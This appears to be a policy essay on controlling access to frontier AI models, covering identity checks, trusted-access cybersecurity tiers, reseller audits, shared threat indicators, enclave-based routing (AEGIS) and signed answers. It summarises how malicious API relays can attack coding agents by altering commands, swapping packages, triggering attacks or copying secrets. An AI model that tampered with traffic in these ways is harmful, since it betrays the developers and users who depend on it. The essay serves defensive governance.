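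Egan and Heim (2023) proposed identity checks for cloud customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A cloud company would identify any customer that bought enough computing to train a leading model, along with anyone who owned at least 25% of that customer. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds regular audits and penalties up to criminal prosecution.

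These proposals are mainly about training models. Egan and Heim left the running of models for later work, and Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell ready-made models, though they thought the same duties could help there. A computing threshold wouldn't work for such services, because someone can plan a cyberattack with a hundred prompts, which use almost no computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a version that suits hosted models better, in which the platform verifies each API customer, keeps request logs traceable to that customer, and opens the logs to regulators or auditors under documented procedures. AWS and Google Cloud already have the account and logging systems this would need.

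### Privacy, cost and competition

Heim and colleagues thought the loss of privacy would be manageable because few companies train leading models, and data-protection law protects people more strictly than companies. That argument is much weaker for services that millions of people use, some of them to ask about their health. Foreign customers also worry that the American government could get access to their data. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 it used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that a cloud company could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government instead of the American one.

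Identity checks would also cost more relative to a chatbot subscription than to a large training run. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, but they expected their own scheme to be cheap because it would cover few customers, all of whom could afford it. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and an identity check would add almost nothing to that. If the check cost $2, it would take a tenth of a chatbot subscriber's first $20 payment.

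Large cloud companies could absorb these costs more easily than a small routing service, so strict rules might increase their dominance of the market. Some also own part of the developers they would have to police. Heim and colleagues warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such arrangements and gave Amazon's partnership with Anthropic as an example. They proposed outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the cloud companies. Without such measures, Amazon's compliance with a duty to report problems with Claude would depend heavily on its goodwill.

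### Identity checks that rise with risk

A developer can spare most users identity checks by requiring them only where misuse could do serious harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous access to basic systems for learning, registration for more capable ones, and full identification and logging only for vetted organisations that use the most powerful models. A pupil who wants help with fractions would then not have to prove their identity, and no additional company would store their identity documents.

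OpenAI has used a simpler version since April 2025. Organisations that want its advanced API models must submit a physical identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. The reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once would have needed a document for each one if a similar rule had covered them all. Resellers' suppliers already recruit people to pass such checks, so the rule would make pools of accounts more expensive but wouldn't prevent them.

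According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for identification when someone uses certain capabilities or during routine checks. A contractor, Persona, verifies the documents. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced its June policy so that people with flagged accounts could appeal instead of losing access outright. Users have criticised how long Persona keeps data and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

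Mistakes in identity checks can harm customers. *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, Anthropic shut out a subscriber living in a country where it sells Claude.

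Even a correct customer check covers only the account holder, not the patients who use a hospital's chatbot or a thief with a stolen API key.

### Trusted access for security work

People are more willing to identify themselves if they get something in return. Under a trusted-access programme, a developer loosens a model's safeguards for customers who prove that they need this for legitimate work, usually in cybersecurity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a process in which an organisation applies, the developer or a third party checks its legal status, security and staff, and approved people log in with strong authentication such as a hardware key.

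In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much narrower release of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

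OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved closer together. In August, OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its security project, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November announcement of a stronger model, invites security teams to join Daybreak. OpenAI first gave that model to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could supercharge cyberattacks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Anthropic now lets individual researchers apply for access that includes recent Mythos models.

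Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides the work into tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming and fixing flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, to test them | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

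The programme also lets Anthropic identify customers who use Claude through a cloud platform. For example, a bank's administrator opens a free Anthropic account, enters the bank's AWS account number and sets up a role in AWS that proves control of that account. Anthropic then knows which organisation controls the AWS account, and can loosen the safeguards for it and tighten them again if the bank breaks the rules. Customers of some apps built on Claude can link their accounts in a similar way.

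Cloud platforms joined the programme at different times. An earlier version was open to customers on Foundry but not yet on Bedrock. In October Anthropic said Bedrock still lacked the human review of safety flags that the programme normally requires. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arrived, Anthropic would therefore admit only Bedrock customers who were exempt from data retention. Oddly, this meant that looser safeguards were available only to Bedrock customers whose prompts nobody stored. OpenAI warned of similar limits on other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

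The programme deals with stolen keys more directly by requiring members to replace API keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would then work for three and a half more days on average, which is still plenty of time for a thief who can send 200,000 requests in two minutes. Anthropic already requires the two higher tiers to turn off API keys in its own console, and will require the same of the Defense tier from 15 December.

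Anthropic also restricts what approved firms may pass on to their clients. By default, these firms may use the looser safeguards only to protect their own systems. With separate approval, a firm's staff can use Claude to test a client's network and give the client a finished report. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves. This restriction prevents an approved firm from openly reselling its privileges, but it also rules out some useful products.

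Small firms have more to prove. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. A skilled tester who works alone can get only Defense Access. Applicants may also compete with OpenAI, which has its own product for finding software flaws, Codex Security. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that a third party could run the checks in such cases. A third party would be fairer to a rival and perhaps more willing to refuse a large customer.

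It is hard to judge how well these programmes prevent misuse, because neither OpenAI in April nor Anthropic in October said how many applicants it had refused or how many approved users had later broken the rules.

### Duties and audits for resellers

Contracts or laws could require every authorised reseller to identify its buyers, disclose where it sends their requests, label each buyer's traffic and close an account when the developer asks. Reputable resellers already do some of this.

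Experience in banking suggests that such duties need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

An auditor could test a reseller by posing as a customer, as PIRG's researchers did when they signed up as toymakers. The auditor would try to buy access with false details, then check whether the developer received a separate label for the account. If a reseller skipped its checks on one sign-up in ten, 20 random attempts would have an 88% chance of catching at least one skipped check. This would cost little, and nobody would have to read real customers' prompts. Heim and colleagues also favour spot checks on cloud companies.

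Audits would do little about shadow APIs, because auditors could rarely identify who runs them. Developers can more easily tighten checks on the routes resellers use to get accounts. In February Anthropic said it had strengthened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. The stricter checks also apply to genuine students and founders.

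### Sharing warnings between companies

A reseller banned from Anthropic's API can move to Bedrock or to OpenAI. Companies can respond by sharing threat indicators, such as the internet addresses and payment details that several fraudulent accounts have in common. Anthropic noticed that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek used the same payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. The company shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

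Indicators such as suspicious addresses can connect accounts without revealing prompts, so an attacker would gain much less by spreading requests over ten accounts. But sharing has to be fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a monthly list of addresses would have arrived too late. Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts its partners closed because of its warnings.

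Companies may also hesitate to share information because they compete. Egan and Heim point out that American antitrust law may restrict what rivals tell each other, and they recommend that the government publish guidance. A list of addresses used for fraud should be easier to defend than a list of customers, which companies could use to poach each other's customers or to agree to refuse a particular one.

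Sharing can also spread mistakes. Suppose four companies each wrongly ban one honest customer in a thousand, independently of one another. If each automatically copied the others' bans, an honest customer of all four would have about a 0.4% chance of losing access at each company, up from 0.1%, and any wrongful ban would apply at all four. A warning from another company should therefore prompt a closer look instead of an automatic ban, especially when it concerns an address that a whole university might share.

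### Routers that cannot read the traffic

Identity checks and shared warnings mainly help the developer. A programmer who uses a relay needs protection from the relay itself, which can read passwords in a prompt or change a command in the answer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a router that prevents both with a hardware enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into.

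Only the code that handles prompts and answers runs inside the enclave. The operator publishes this code, and a customer can inspect it, rebuild it and calculate its hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. A public log records each release, which makes it hard for the operator to show different customers different versions. Before each session, the hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the program it is running, a step called attestation. The customer's software sends the prompt only if that hash matches the one calculated from the published code.

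The enclave then asks the operator's ordinary server which developer account to use. The server sees the customer's router key and the amount of use but not the text. The enclave attaches that account's credentials, forwards the request unchanged to one of a few fixed addresses, and returns the answer unchanged.

The researchers tried four attacks on an ordinary router: altering a command, swapping a software package for a malicious lookalike, attacking only when a chosen trigger appeared, and copying secrets. All four worked on the router, but AEGIS blocked them. AEGIS also completed all 300 test requests sent through OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, including 2 milliseconds for the enclave and its checks. For a 4-megabyte request, such as one with large images, the delay was 183 milliseconds.

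Customers still have to trust the published code, but at 851 lines it is short enough for them to review, perhaps with an AI assistant. When the researchers planted ten faults in a test version, OpenAI's Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. Commercial routers that use enclaves already exist, but the most similar open one has more than eight times as much code, counted the same way, and its customers can verify it only after sending their prompts.

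AEGIS also doesn't hide the size and timing of encrypted messages from the operator, and other research has reconstructed text from such information. The design assumes that the hardware is sound and that the company receiving the messages next is honest. If that company is another relay, it can read the full messages.

None of this lets a developer identify the user. AEGIS replaces the customer's router key with the operator's credentials, so Anthropic would see an ordinary request from the operator's account. If a hundred customers shared that account and one tried to build malware, Anthropic would find it as hard as before to identify that customer. The operator could no longer help by reading the prompts, though it could search its usage records for a customer who was active at the time of the request.

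A redesigned enclave could add a stable code for each customer, and customers could check that it added nothing else. The developer could then block one person, but the code would be only as reliable as the operator's sign-up checks. A shadow API has no reason to adopt this design. It might adopt the present one, which would protect its buyers from theft but leave the developer's regional limits as easy to evade as they are now.

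### Proof of which model answered

The fingerprinting that Zhang and colleagues used can only suggest that a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. A signed answer would give the buyer much firmer evidence. The company running the model would attach a digital signature covering the answer and the model's name, and the buyer's software could check the signature with a public key. If the reseller changed a word or used another model, the check would fail.

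The signature should also cover the request. Otherwise a reseller could shorten the buyer's question to save money and return a genuine answer to the shorter one. On Bedrock, AWS would have to sign, because it runs the model and Anthropic never sees the answer.

The main obstacle to signatures is that the company running the model has to cooperate, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out, whereas AEGIS works with developers' existing APIs. A signature also can't stop a relay from reading passwords in the request. If the signature arrives only at the end of a long answer, a coding agent may already have run a malicious command from the beginning. But researchers who evaluate models can wait for the full answer, and signatures would let them show readers which model they actually tested.

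Developers may hesitate to sign answers because anyone who buys a relay's saved conversations as training data could use the signatures to confirm that the answers came from Claude. Like attested routing, signatures would also not identify the user. A researcher in Shanghai could receive a validly signed answer through a reseller that OpenAI had never approved.

### The remedies compared

The table shows what each remedy would add to the three functions of control. "In use" means that at least one company applies the remedy to some customers.

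| Remedy | Seeing | Enforcing | Revoking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on cloud companies | Links accounts to real customers, but not to those customers' users | Makes the cloud company refuse prohibited customers | Lets a regulator demand that it close an account | Proposed |
| Tiered identity checks | Show who opened an account | Keep some capabilities for verified customers | Make it harder to return after a ban | In use |
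| Trusted-access programmes | Show the organisation behind a linked cloud account | Limit who gets looser safeguards, and for what work | Let the developer withdraw those privileges | In use |
| Reseller duties with audits | Show separate buyers, if the reseller is honest | Expose resellers that skip checks | Let the developer have one buyer removed | Proposed |
| Shared threat indicators | Connect accounts at different companies | Prompt closer checks | Help find accounts that replace banned ones | In use |
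| Attested routing | Hides text from the relay and tells the developer nothing new | Stops the relay altering requests or answers | No help | AEGIS tested, other designs in use |
| Signed answers | Show the user which model answered | Expose substituted or altered answers | No help | Proposed |
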